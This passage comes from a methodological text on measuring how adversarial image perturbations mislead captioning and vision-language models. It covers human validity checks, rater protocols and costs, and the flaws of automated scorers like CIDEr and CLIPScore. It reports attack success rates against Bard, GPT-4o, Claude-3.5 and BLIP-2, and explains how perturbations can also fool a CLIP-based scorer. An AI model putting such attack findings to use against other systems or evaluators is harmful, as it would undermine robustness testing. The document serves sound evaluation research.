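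In 39% of the invalid images, a majority of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The researchers call these images "deceptive" because they seem to show a clear example of something else. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object. Deceptive images are the bigger problem for a captioning test, because the model would describe what people see fluently and sensibly, and the evaluator would record a successful attack.

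Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before they were altered. Participants' accuracy averaged about 64% on the altered images, about 25% lower than on the clean ones, so they also made mistakes on the clean ones. Because the validity rule uses only answers to the altered versions, it does not separate damage done by the attack from a photograph that was poor to begin with. An evaluator can separate the two by also requiring that people recognise the clean version.

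When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The correction could only raise accuracy, because they checked only images that the model had got wrong. Any of the other 7,371 images that had become unrecognisable stayed in the test and counted as correct answers. Checking a random sample of all the altered images would avoid this bias.

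The 28% figure is not a reliable estimate for captioning. All three raters belonged to the research team, and CIFAR10 images are so small that changing a few pixels can remove an important feature. The attacked model had also been trained to resist attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which images made to fool models trained this way also fooled people more easily. Another study they cite found that images made with ordinary models fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Most attacks on captioning models use ordinary encoders and larger photographs, so the share of invalid images is probably lower, but this is an untested guess.

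Dong and colleagues call their changes imperceptible but report no test of this with people. If 5 of the 22 photographs that Bard misdescribed no longer showed a recognisable object, excluding them would lower the attack's success rate from 22% to about 18% (17 of 95). Among the four chatbots, such images would most inflate the error rates of those that answered everything, since Bing Chat could avoid an error by refusing a badly damaged image.

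### Noticing a change and recognising the content

Several studies ask people about altered images without asking what the images show. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) describes a test for attacks that ignore the perturbation budget, for example by recolouring large parts of a picture. Each participant first passes checks for colour blindness and understanding, then rates how heavily modified 106 images look. Fifty of the images are unaltered and fifty come from the attack. Each combination of attack and model requires 3,000 altered and 3,000 unaltered images, at least ten ratings per image, and therefore at least 600 people.

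*SCOOTER* (2025) uses a similar set of 106 images and a five-point scale from "Definitely Modified" to "Definitely Real". A rating counts as correct if it falls on the side of the scale that matches whether the image was modified. The study also includes attention checks.

These tests measure whether people notice an attack, which matters if the attacker needs to avoid suspicion, but they do not show whether the image is valid. A cat recolored purple is obviously modified but still a cat, while an image that looks natural may no longer contain one. An evaluator who used such ratings to screen images for a captioning test would discard valid images that look modified and keep invalid ones that look natural.

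Asking people to name the object is a more direct check. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), a study of software agents in simulated scenes, altered the shape and, separately, the texture of 30 objects, with a budget of 32/255. For each of the 60 resulting pictures, ten Mechanical Turk workers picked the object's category, giving 600 answers. They had no time limit, which suits a validity check because the question is whether the object is still recognisable at all.

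The researchers used this question to compare shape with texture, but it would also work for screening images in a captioning test, with one change. The evaluator should ask people to name the main object in their own words, before they see the clean photograph or the model's caption, because picking from a list can help them guess an object they would not have recognised unaided.

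## What human rating costs in time and money

Three people can judge the captions for a hundred images in an afternoon, but the work grows with every model, attack and perturbation budget an evaluator adds. Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018) called human evaluation the "gold standard" for the captions they studied in *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, where "adversarial" refers to a way of training models, not to attacks. How much the ratings cost depends on how carefully researchers collect them.

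### Running a rating study

Raters need written instructions that define a wrong caption and apply the definition to examples. *Evaluating Automatically Generated Phoneme Captions for Images* (van der Hout, D'Haese and colleagues, 2020) showed raters sample captions from both ends of the scale before they started. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), a study of whether texts match images, had raters describe each image to themselves before comparing that description with the text. This may keep a fluent but wrong caption from influencing what raters think they see.

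A trial run shows whether people can follow the instructions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) ranked 14 vision-language models by their long captions. Raters first scored each caption from 1 to 5, but their scores were inconsistent because most captions covered the main content and differed only in details. The researchers therefore had them choose the better of two captions or call a tie. This works well for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a caption is wrong, since both captions in a pair may be wrong. A yes-or-no question under a fixed rule, such as "Is any statement in this caption false?", suits a robustness test better.

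Researchers also have to select raters. *What You See is What You Read?* accepted only Mechanical Turk workers from four English-speaking countries who had completed more than 5,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. Such a record suggests that a worker is reliable, but not that they understand the rule for this task. In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) used a qualification task and reviewed the answers. Their workers decided whether two sentences contradicted each other and had to give a short written reason.

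Researchers can catch inattentive raters with control items, whose correct answers are already known. van der Hout and colleagues put one very good and one very bad caption in every list of 30. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people whether captions correctly described images, and included one correct and one randomly mismatched pair in every 20. When a worker got a control item wrong, the researchers checked the whole task by hand. They rejected 807 of 2,969 completed tasks, about 27%. Such easy controls catch careless workers but not those who misunderstand the rule, so an evaluator should probably add a few borderline captions with agreed answers.

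Raters should not know which model wrote a caption or whether it describes a clean or an adversarial image. The evaluator can mix the captions and show the clean photograph beside each one, because visible grain in an adversarial image would reveal the attack. Different raters then check separately whether the altered image is still recognisable.

Several people should rate each caption without seeing one another's answers. An odd number of raters always produces a majority on a yes-or-no question, but a narrow majority may hide doubt. Dognin and colleagues asked five people whether a person or a machine had written a caption. The researchers accepted an answer only if at least four raters agreed, and otherwise recorded a disagreement. In a robustness test, an experienced rater can settle these disagreements, provided the evaluator keeps the original votes.

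### A detailed example: THumB

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes its rating protocol, THumB, in unusual detail. The study used 500 photographs from COCO, each with five captions, four from different models and one from a person. Raters gave every caption two scores from 1 to 5, precision for how accurate it is and recall for how much of the important content it covers. The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for problems such as poor grammar or needless length.

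The rules cover many doubtful cases. A caption gets 4 for precision if it contains a minor error, such as calling a red object pink, or a detail that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. To judge recall, raters consider what picture the caption brings to mind, and they give a low score if the caption would fit many very different pictures.

Raters also correct errors before scoring recall, so that a caption doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. For a photograph of an otter with two frisbees, "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" gets 3 for precision because the animal and the number are wrong. It still gets 4 for recall because raters score it as if it had mentioned an otter and two frisbees. "There is something on something" gets 5 for precision but 1 for recall, because it is true but gives almost no information.

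The first four authors did all the rating. They developed the rules while scoring 250 captions, then scored the other 2,250. The captions for each image appeared in random order, so the raters did not know which model had written each one. One person scored all the captions for an image, and another checked the scores and changed them where necessary. A third person later reviewed the scores for 100 captions and changed none of them.

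Showing one rater another's score probably takes less time than collecting two independent ratings, but it provides weaker evidence that people agree. Someone who sees a colleague's score may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. The raters had also designed the study, so they were well informed but not neutral.

THumB revealed omissions that standard automated scores did not reflect. One photograph shows a broken hydrant spraying water over a street and creating a rainbow. A model's caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", got 5 for precision but 3 for recall because it left out the rainbow. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5 for both. Yet the model's caption scored higher on CIDEr, 205.2 to 120.5.

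Across all 500 photographs, human captions averaged 4.35 for recall, compared with 3.97 for the best model, but they scored lower on CIDEr, at 111.5 to the model's 141.8.

Kasai and colleagues' separate scales for precision and recall would distinguish failures that a single score combines, though they did not test adversarial images. If an attack changes "A golden retriever runs along a beach" to "An animal outdoors", precision stays at 5 while recall falls. If the caption becomes "A horse runs along a beach", precision falls. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no result could count a caption as wrong if its precision score is 3 or lower, which would ignore minor slips.

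### What researchers have paid

Pay varies widely with the task. For *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) hired a professional annotation company whose workers explained each error in a caption and drew a box around the relevant part of the image. A reviewer then corrected their work, and others inspected random samples. The table compares the pay in this study with the pay in three crowdsourced studies, before platform fees.

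| Study | What each person did | Judgments per item | Pay per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Hout and colleagues | Rated how well a caption fits an image | 5 | $0.02 |
| Chun and colleagues, first round | Decided whether a caption is correct and explained any doubts | 1 | $0.07 |
| Chun and colleagues, second round | Decided whether a caption is correct | 1 | $0.03 |
| Gao and colleagues | Explained the error and marked it on the image | 1, plus a review | about $0.30 |
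| Ahn and colleagues | Decided whether two sentences contradict each other and gave a reason | 5 | $0.50 |

The lowest rates leave little time for careful reading. Van der Hout and colleagues paid $0.60 for a list of 30 captions. Even at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that pays for about five minutes, or ten seconds per caption. Ahn and colleagues aimed for about $18 an hour, so their $0.50 payment covered about 100 seconds.

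Researchers can also underestimate how long the work takes. Chun and colleagues found in a trial that people needed four to eight minutes for 20 captions, and they set the first round's pay so that workers could earn $15 an hour. But the average task in that round took 9.5 minutes, which works out at less than $9 an hour. Tasks in the second round required less work but took 13.8 minutes on average, so these times probably include breaks. The two averages are about 28 and 41 seconds per caption, so 30 seconds is a reasonable planning figure for short captions.

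### The cost of a full test

Suppose an evaluator tests N images on M models with A attacks at B perturbation budgets. If R people rate each caption, each rating takes s seconds and the hourly wage is w, then

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N \times M \times A \times B \times R \times s}{3600}, \qquad \text{cost} = w \times \text{hours}$$

A thorough but realistic test might use 1,000 images, six models, four attacks and three budgets, which produces 72,000 captions. With three raters per caption and 30 seconds per rating, the work takes 1,800 hours. At $18 an hour it costs $32,400, and one person working 40 hours a week would need 45 weeks. Rating 100 captions from one model the same way takes 2.5 hours and costs $45.

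The actual cost would be higher. Rating the six models' captions for the clean images adds 150 hours. If two items in every 20 are controls, the total rises to about 2,167 hours, or $39,000. A 20% platform fee, the rate Chun and colleagues paid in their second round, brings it to $46,800. This excludes the check that the altered images are recognisable and the researchers' time.

Long captions cost much more to rate. Cheng and colleagues found that comparing two detailed captions took 142 seconds on average, so their 6,522 comparisons took about 257 hours. If each rating in the example took that long, the test would take 8,520 hours and cost $153,360. Judging one long caption should take less time than comparing two, but probably much more than 30 seconds.

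Disagreement between raters raises the cost because it is why each caption goes to more than one rater. Suppose 22% of captions are truly wrong, and a single rater misjudges 10% of the correct captions and 10% of the wrong ones. The measured rate of wrong captions would be 27.6%, because there are more correct captions to misjudge than wrong ones. If three such raters made independent mistakes, their majority vote would misjudge 2.8% of captions, and the measured rate would be 23.6%.

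Some disagreement between raters is about the caption itself, and extra votes may not resolve it. In *CapArena*, different people agreed on about 78% of a sample of repeated comparisons. Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreements to legitimate differences over which parts of an image matter most. Giving raters a clearer rule can prevent some of these disagreements, and may be cheaper than hiring more raters.

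An evaluator can also save money by asking for a third rating only when the first two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third rating can't overturn two matching ones. If two raters disagree on 20% of the captions, the work falls from 1,800 hours to 1,320, and the cost from $32,400 to $23,760.

A riskier way to save time and money is to let a program choose which captions people see. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to find captions that probably contained errors, and only 7.3% of those it selected had none. This collects errors efficiently, but the selected captions can't be used to estimate how often a captioning model makes them. Chun and colleagues used five models to select pairs for people to check, and found that the choice of model could change which systems ranked highest. An evaluator who selects captions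 this way should also have people rate a random sample of the rest.

### How many images a comparison needs

Paying for more raters makes each judgment more reliable, but it does not make 100 images represent all images any better. If k of n captions are wrong, the measured rate is p = k/n. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

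Bard made 22 errors in 100 images, which gives an interval of about 15% to 31% for its error rate. If it made 220 errors in 1,000 images, the interval would narrow to 19.5% to 24.7%. Rating the larger sample would cost ten times as much but make the interval only about three times narrower.

Comparing two models takes more images still. Let p₁ and p₂ be their true failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

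$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent images per model. The table shows the requirement when one model fails on 22% of images, along with the cost of rating both models' captions under the earlier assumptions.

| Other model's failure rate | Images per model | Hours of rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 6,947 | 347 | $6,252 |
| 27% | 1,158 | 58 | $1,042 |
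| 32% | 306 | 15 | $275 |
| 45% | 63 | 3 | $57 |

The 72,000 captions in the earlier example come from only 1,000 photographs, and a photograph that misleads a model at one perturbation budget will often mislead it at another, so the captions do not provide the independent images needed.

Testing both models on the same photographs can reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the variation between easy and hard images. If 15% of the photographs mislead exactly one of the two models, about 470 photographs are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 22% from one of 27%, instead of 1,158 per model. The reduction is largest when the same photographs tend to mislead both models.

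Small human studies can detect large differences. One hundred images were easily enough to separate Bard from ERNIE Bot, which failed on 86% of them. Kasai and colleagues used four raters and 500 photographs, and clearly separated human captions (total score 4.56) from those of the best model (4.25). The two best models scored 4.25 and 4.21 with overlapping 90% intervals, so the study gives little reason to prefer either.

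When the expected difference is large, careful ratings of 100 images may be more useful than careless ratings of 1,000. If raters misunderstand what counts as wrong, rating more images makes the estimate more precise but does not correct their mistake.

### Delays that money does not remove

Hiring more raters shortens a study, but researchers still have to write and test the instructions, train the raters and resolve disagreements. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings between October 2024 and February 2025. A company can update a commercial model several times in such a period, possibly without announcing it. If researchers request captions throughout the study, the captions may come from different versions of the model.

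If researchers collect all the captions in one short run before rating begins, and save each with the date and model version, the results will describe a single version of each model. They may still be out of date by publication.

Each new model needs its own ratings because it produces new captions. In the 72,000-caption example, adding a seventh model takes 300 hours and costs $5,400. Adding a fifth attack takes 450 hours and costs $8,100, because people have to rate its effect on all six models. Cheng and colleagues considered it impractical to have people rate every model of interest, even without attacks. If different people rate the new captions months later, they may also apply the rule more or less strictly. Having them rate some of the old captions too would reveal such a shift, though it would add a few ratings.

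Human rating causes the most serious delays for adaptive attacks, which use the score of one attempt to choose the next. If an attack makes 1,000 attempts on each image, and even if only one rater scores each caption, taking 30 seconds, a single image would need more than eight hours of rating and a thousand images would need over 8,300 hours. More raters could work on different images at the same time, but they could not speed up the attack on any one image, because each attempt depends on the previous score.

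In their work on misleading texts, Ahn and colleagues used programs to test each candidate text and people for a separate evaluation. An evaluator of captions can do the same, using an automated scorer to guide the attack and raters to judge a sample of the final captions. The sample should be random, because an attack that adapts to a program's scores may find captions that the program wrongly counts as failures.

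## Scoring captions by word overlap and image-text similarity

A program can score thousands of captions in minutes, which removes most of the cost and delay of human rating. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) found 71 automated scorers in 314 papers on captioning. Most of the papers relied on just five: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. All five compare a model's caption with reference captions, without using the image. CLIPScore, a newer scorer, compares the caption with the image.

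### Comparing a caption with reference captions

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures what share of a caption's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference caption. If p₁ to p₄ are those shares, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where B is a penalty for captions shorter than the reference, and equals 1 if there is nothing to penalise. BLEU-1 uses only single words.

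Suppose the reference is "a dog running on the beach" and the model's caption is "a cat running on the beach". The caption matches 5 of 6 words, 3 of 5 word pairs, 2 of 4 three-word sequences and 1 of 3 four-word sequences, so its BLEU-4 score is about 0.54. The caption "a puppy runs along the shore" could also describe the same photograph correctly, but it shares only "a" and "the" with the reference and no word pairs. Its BLEU-4 score is 0, which is lower than the score of the caption with the wrong animal.

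Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a scorer specifically for captions. It compares a caption with several reference captions at once, and gives less weight to words that appear in the captions of many images. CIDEr first reduces words to their stems, so that "runs" and "running" match. The weight of a word sequence k in a caption c is

$$g_k(c) = \frac{h_k(c)}{\sum_l h_l(c)} \, \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

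Here hₖ(c) is the number of times the sequence occurs in the caption, and the sum covers all sequences of the same length. |I| is the number of images in the collection, and dₖ is the number of images with at least one reference caption containing the sequence. If gₙ(c) is the list of weights for all sequences of n words, and s₁ to s_m are the reference captions, then

$$\text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c) \cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\| \, \|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

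The last fraction is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights.

Suppose that "a" appears in the reference captions of every image, "on" and "the" in those of half the images, and "dog", "cat", "running" and "beach" in 5% each. With CIDEr's weights, the single-word cosine similarity between the cat caption and its reference is about 0.68, compared with 0.83 if every word had the same weight. CIDEr therefore penalises the wrong animal more than a plain word count does, but the caption still gets about two-thirds of the full single-word score.

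The formula gives values from 0 to 1, but the usual software multiplies them by 10, and many researchers then multiply the result by 100. A score of 1.29 in one paper may therefore mean the same as 129 in another.

SPICE, which Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, introduced, compares the facts in two captions. A parser breaks each caption into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. If P is the share of the caption's facts that match the references and R is the share of the references' facts that the caption includes, then

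$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the beach example, a parser might extract three facts from the reference: a dog, a beach, and a dog running on a beach. From the model's caption, it might extract a cat, a beach, and a cat running on a beach. Only the beach matches, so P, R and the score are all one-third. The wrong animal makes two of the three facts wrong, which is closer to how a person would see the mistake.

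SPICE, though, depends on correct parsing and a dictionary of synonyms, and both can fail. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) scored a caption about a man in a life jacket in a small boat, which got 2.19 on CIDEr and 0.40 on SPICE. Changing "man" to "guy" and "jacket" to "vest" lowered the scores to 0.65 and 0.00, while adding "at sunset" to the original caption lowered them only to 2.01 and 0.36. A harmless rewording can therefore lower the scores far more than an extra detail does, even if that detail is false.

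### Comparing a caption with the image

CLIPScore compares the vectors that CLIP produces for an image and a caption. With v as the image's vector and c as the caption's, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

The highest possible score is 2.5, but typical scores are below 1 because even a good caption usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its image.

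An evaluator can compute CLIPScore without reference captions, so a model can be tested on any photograph. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes a variant, RefCLIPScore, for images that have references. It combines CLIPScore with the caption's similarity to the closest reference.

*CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the scorer, reports that the scorer agreed with human judgments better than CIDEr and SPICE did in tests on several collections, and that RefCLIPScore agreed better still. CLIPScore did well on clip art and on image descriptions written for blind readers, but was relatively weaker on news captions, which often require knowledge that isn't visible in the picture.

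### Which image the scorer should see

In a robustness test, an image alteration that misleads a captioning model built on CLIP may also mislead CLIPScore. Ordinary validation of CLIPScore does not reveal this weakness.

After an attack, LLaVA described the photograph of a cat as a black bear on a log. If CLIPScore compares that caption with the adversarial image, the attack may also have moved the image's vector towards "bear". The wrong caption would then score well, and the evaluator would miss the failure. A more robust model that still described a cat could score badly, so in the worst case CLIPScore would rank the vulnerable model above the robust one.

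CLIP is easy to mislead in this way. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked it directly on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its classification accuracy fell to 0%, both with ViT-B/32, the encoder CLIPScore uses, and with a related encoder. In another test, with a budget of only 2/255, CLIP failed to rank a correct caption first for 99.81% of the adversarial images from COCO. Silva and colleagues did not calculate CLIPScore on these images, but CLIPScore relies on the same comparison between image and text vectors.

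Using a scorer with a different encoder provides uncertain protection. When Silva and colleagues made adversarial images on one version of CLIP and tested them on another with a different type of encoder, the attack succeeded only 6.39% of the time. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.01% in a similar test of a newer attack, which also changes one word of the text.

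The evaluator should therefore score every caption against the clean image, which it already has, so that the alteration can't affect the scorer. Vision-language judges should also be given the clean image, because altered images can mislead them too. BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE avoid the problem because they don't take images as input.

Unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNet-A, have no clean version to score captions against. If the scorer relies on an encoder like the one the photographs were selected to fool, it may make the same mistake as the captioning model. Reference captions or human ratings are safer for these images.

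### Falling scores on BLIP-2

Silva and colleagues also tested captions from BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, on 1,000 random images from COCO. They altered the images using a CLIP encoder of the same type as BLIP-2's, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the average scores for clean images, the older Co-Attack method, and their own attack. The last column is calculated from their figures.

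| Scorer | Clean images | Co-Attack | New attack | Fall under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.7595 | 0.6654 | 0.4000 | 47% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.3725 | 0.2895 | 0.0558 | 85% |
| SPICE | 0.2255 | 0.1790 | 0.0252 | 89% |
| CIDEr | 1.2912 | 0.9810 | 0.0716 | 94% |

All four scorers rank the attacks in the same order, and the new attack clearly does severe damage. But scores for the same captions fall by 47% to 94% depending on the scorer, so none of these percentages can be read as the share of captions that became wrong.

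BLEU-1 falls least, probably because words such as "a", "of" and "with" appear in captions of almost anything. A score of 0.40 may be close to what unrelated captions would get. The evaluator can measure that baseline for each metric by scoring each clean caption against the references for a different photograph.

The scores also don't distinguish between different kinds of failure. The published examples use photographs of food, a skier, and two girls with donuts. After the attack, one caption describes a painting of a woman with a flower in her hair, and another repeats "black and white image of a" until it breaks off. Both would get very low scores, although only the first reads like a real description.

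### Counting captions below a similarity threshold

Yu and colleagues asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to describe adversarial images in 50 words or fewer. They used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between image and caption, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell below the average for the original inputs.

They also calculated the success rate at 41 fixed thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.005, and averaged the results. These are the figures for their own attack:

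| Model | Success, below the clean average | Average similarity | Success, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10.50% | 0.2973 | 51.29% |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.80% | 0.3017 | 49.08% |
| Claude-3.5 | 67.71% | 0.2981 | 50.95% |
| GPT-4o | 67.46% | 0.3299 | 35.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.37% | 0.3264 | 37.11% |

BLIP-2 looks the most robust in the first column and the least robust in the last, probably because the first method compares each model with its own clean captions, while the second applies the same fixed thresholds to every model. If BLIP-2's captions already had low similarity on clean images, they would fall below many of those thresholds without any attack.

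The average over thresholds also contains less information than it seems to. If every caption's similarity s lies between 0.20 and 0.40, the share of thresholds above it is about (0.40 − s)/0.20. Averaging over all captions gives

$$\text{average success rate} \approx \frac{0.40 - \bar{s}}{0.20}$$

where s̄ is the average similarity. For BLIP-2 this gives 51.35%, almost exactly the reported 51.29%, and the other four models also come within about 0.7 percentage points. The figure is therefore the average similarity on a different scale. It avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but it doesn't tell anyone how many captions are wrong.

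The clean average is a questionable cut-off too. If a model's clean captions are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below it before any attack, yet BLIP-2's rate is only 10.50%. Yu and colleagues may have excluded images whose clean captions were already below average, as they exclude earlier failures in their other tests, but they do not say so for this one. They also do not say in the main text whether they gave CLIP the clean or the adversarial image, which matters a great deal for the reasons above.

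One comparison between a new attack and an older one needs no threshold. It counts how often each attack left a lower similarity than the other on the same image. On GPT-4o, the new attack's similarity was lower for 576 images, and the older attack's was lower for 347. If CLIP compared the captions with the clean images, this is reasonable evidence that the new attack changes the captions more, though both captions in a pair could still be right, or both wrong.

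### Agreement with raters

Researchers usually validate a scorer by measuring its correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Kendall's correlation, a common type based on rankings, a value of 0.5 means the scorer and the raters put 75% of caption pairs in the same order, if there are no ties.

A scorer can be much better at ranking models than at judging single captions. Anderson and colleagues compared scores with human judgments of whole captioning models and found correlations of 0.88 for SPICE and 0.43 for CIDEr. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018) measured agreement with experts on individual captions. Agreement was 0.456 for SPICE and 0.289 for CIDEr, compared with 0.736 among the experts themselves. Averaging over many captions cancels some of a scorer's errors, but counting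 failures requires judging each caption correctly.

Berger and colleagues reran the scorers on several collections of human ratings, including the THumB ratings described earlier. The table shows correlations for three collections, followed by the results of two tests in which the scorer had to choose the better of two captions.

| Scorer | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | THumB | Rejects caption of another image | Prefers corrected caption |
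|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 92.3% | 49.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.375 | 0.224 | 98.0% | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.210 | 94.3% | 67.6% |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 99.3% | 80.8% |

(CIDEr's correlation on the Flickr8k expert ratings is higher here than in the 2018 study, probably because of differences in the calculation. Correlations from different papers are not safe to compare.)

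The last two columns are the most useful for a robustness test. In the second-to-last column, people wrote both captions, but one described a different image, and every scorer nearly always gave the matching caption the higher score. In the last column, people had corrected errors in a model's caption, and the scorer was right if it scored the corrected version higher. BLEU-4 did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, CIDEr did barely better, and CLIPScore was right about 80% of the time.

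These scorers would therefore probably detect an attack that changes the caption's subject from a skier to a painting, but could easily miss one that changes it from a golden retriever to a poodle. They become less suitable as the evaluator counts smaller errors as wrong.

Berger and colleagues also examined why the scorers' results differ from human ratings. In one example, a caption correctly mentioned a blanket that was missing from all the reference captions. A scorer that used the references gave it a low score, one that used only the image gave it a high score, and the human rating was in between. They also combined nine scorers into a weighted total, which matched human ratings better than any single scorer on all five collections they tested. Its correlation on THumB was 0.466, and it scored the corrected caption higher 81.4% of the time, only slightly more often than CLIPScore alone.

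### Tests with deliberately distorted captions

Some researchers have deliberately altered correct captions to test whether scorers rank the altered versions lower. This resembles an attack more closely, since the result is often a fluent sentence with the wrong content. Kilickaya and colleagues used 15,548 pairs of correct and distorted captions. Some distorted captions replaced the person or scene with a random one, so that a man in a boat became a woman in a headscarf. Others came from different photographs with a similar person or scene. The scorer had to give the correct caption the higher score.

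| Distortion | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different person | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Different scene | 62% | 83% | 54% |
| Caption of another photo, similar person | 78% | 83% | 67% |
| Caption of another photo, similar scene | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| All pairs | 73% | 81% | 65% |

When the person was swapped, CIDEr failed to score the right caption higher than the wrong one in 22% of pairs. SPICE did worst throughout, although it had done better than CIDEr on the corrected captions. Neither metric is reliably better at finding errors, so the choice between them depends on the kind of error.

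Cui and colleagues distorted captions in other ways, replacing them with captions of similar images, shuffling their words, or putting in random words. CIDEr and SPICE were good at detecting captions taken from similar images, but weaker at detecting damaged sentence structure. An evaluator who relies on them could therefore underestimate an attack that makes a model write nonsense containing a few of the right words.

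They also trained their own scorer to distinguish human captions from model-written ones. A version trained without distorted examples was even better at this, but it gave high scores to human captions from other images because it had learned to detect human writing, largely regardless of whether the caption was accurate.

### From ordinary captions to attacked ones

A good correlation on ordinary captions can hide the same kind of problem. People wrote all the captions in the Flickr8k ratings, many of them for other photographs, so a scorer can do well there by recognising obvious mismatches. After a strong attack, most captions may be poor, and the evaluator needs to separate the vague ones from the false ones. Kilickaya and colleagues found that SPICE identified irrelevant captions very well but could not effectively separate bad captions from somewhat better ones.

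Correlation also can't be used to set the threshold for counting a caption as a failure. A scorer could rank captions perfectly and still give a badly wrong failure rate if the threshold is too high or too low. To count failures, the evaluator needs the scorer's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, measured on captions of adversarial images. Values measured on clean images may not apply, because the attack changes the kinds of errors in the captions.

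The average CIDEr score, which many robustness studies report, is more limited, but a large fall is strong evidence that an attack changed the captions if the images, references, prompt and scoring software stay the same. In the BLIP-2 test, CIDEr fell from 1.2912 to 0.0716. If the captions that escaped the attack kept an average score of 1.29, at most about 6% of captions escaped.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. A model that writes long captions, or words them differently from the references, will score lower even when it is right, as the human captions did in the study by Kasai and colleagues. Comparing each model's score under attack with its own score on clean images removes only part of this difference, because an attack can also change a caption's length or style.

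A moderate fall does not reveal how many captions became wrong. Let C be the average score of captions that are still right, W the average score of wrong ones, and A the overall average under attack. The failure rate f is then

$$f = \frac{C - A}{C - W}$$

Suppose the average score falls from 120 to 60 and the captions that are still right average 120. The failure rate is 50% if wrong captions average 0, but 75% if they average 40, as they might if they get the background right. The average could also fall to 60 with no wrong captions if every caption became vaguer but remained true.

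Raters could judge a random sample of the captions to estimate C and W, but those judgments would also give the failure rate directly. The formula could then estimate the failure rate at other perturbation budgets without new ratings, as long as C and W stay about the same. A stronger attack may well change both, for example by making the wrong captions less like the references.

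## Replacing the open description with a choice among labels

An evaluator can avoid reading captions by testing the captioning model as a classifier on photographs with known labels, such as "weevil" or "grand piano". In the earlier example of 72,000 captions, this would save all 1,800 hours of rating. The saving is worthwhile only if a model that picks the right label would also have written an acceptable caption.

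### Two routes to a label

In a direct choice, the evaluator shows the model an adversarial image and asks it to pick a label from a list instead of writing a caption. A program compares the answer with the photograph's known label.

The alternative is to keep the caption and add a second model. The captioning model describes the adversarial image as usual, without seeing any labels. The second model then gets the description and the list, but not the image, and picks the label that fits best. (It does not judge how similar two texts are, which is a different use of a language model.)

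Let xᵢ be the adversarial image, L the list of labels, M the model under test and S the second model. The predicted label is

$$\text{direct: } M(x_i, L) \qquad\qquad \text{from the caption: } S(M(x_i), L)$$

Accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted label is correct, and researchers usually report the remaining share as the attack success rate. When the model under test chooses a label directly, the list of labels is part of its input and can affect its answer. When a second model chooses the label from the caption, the list can't affect the caption, but the result includes both models' mistakes.

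### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. Most of their attacks used text, but they also tested image attacks on o1-v, their name for a version of o1 that accepts images.

Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-v photographs from ImageNet-A, and both adversarial and clean versions of images from Attack-Bard, the collection from the 2023 Bard study. The model had to predict each image's class label, and the prompt included the label information. An attack succeeded if the prediction was wrong. The researchers indicate that the image tests used special prompting, but they do not print the prompts or say how many labels o1-v chose from.

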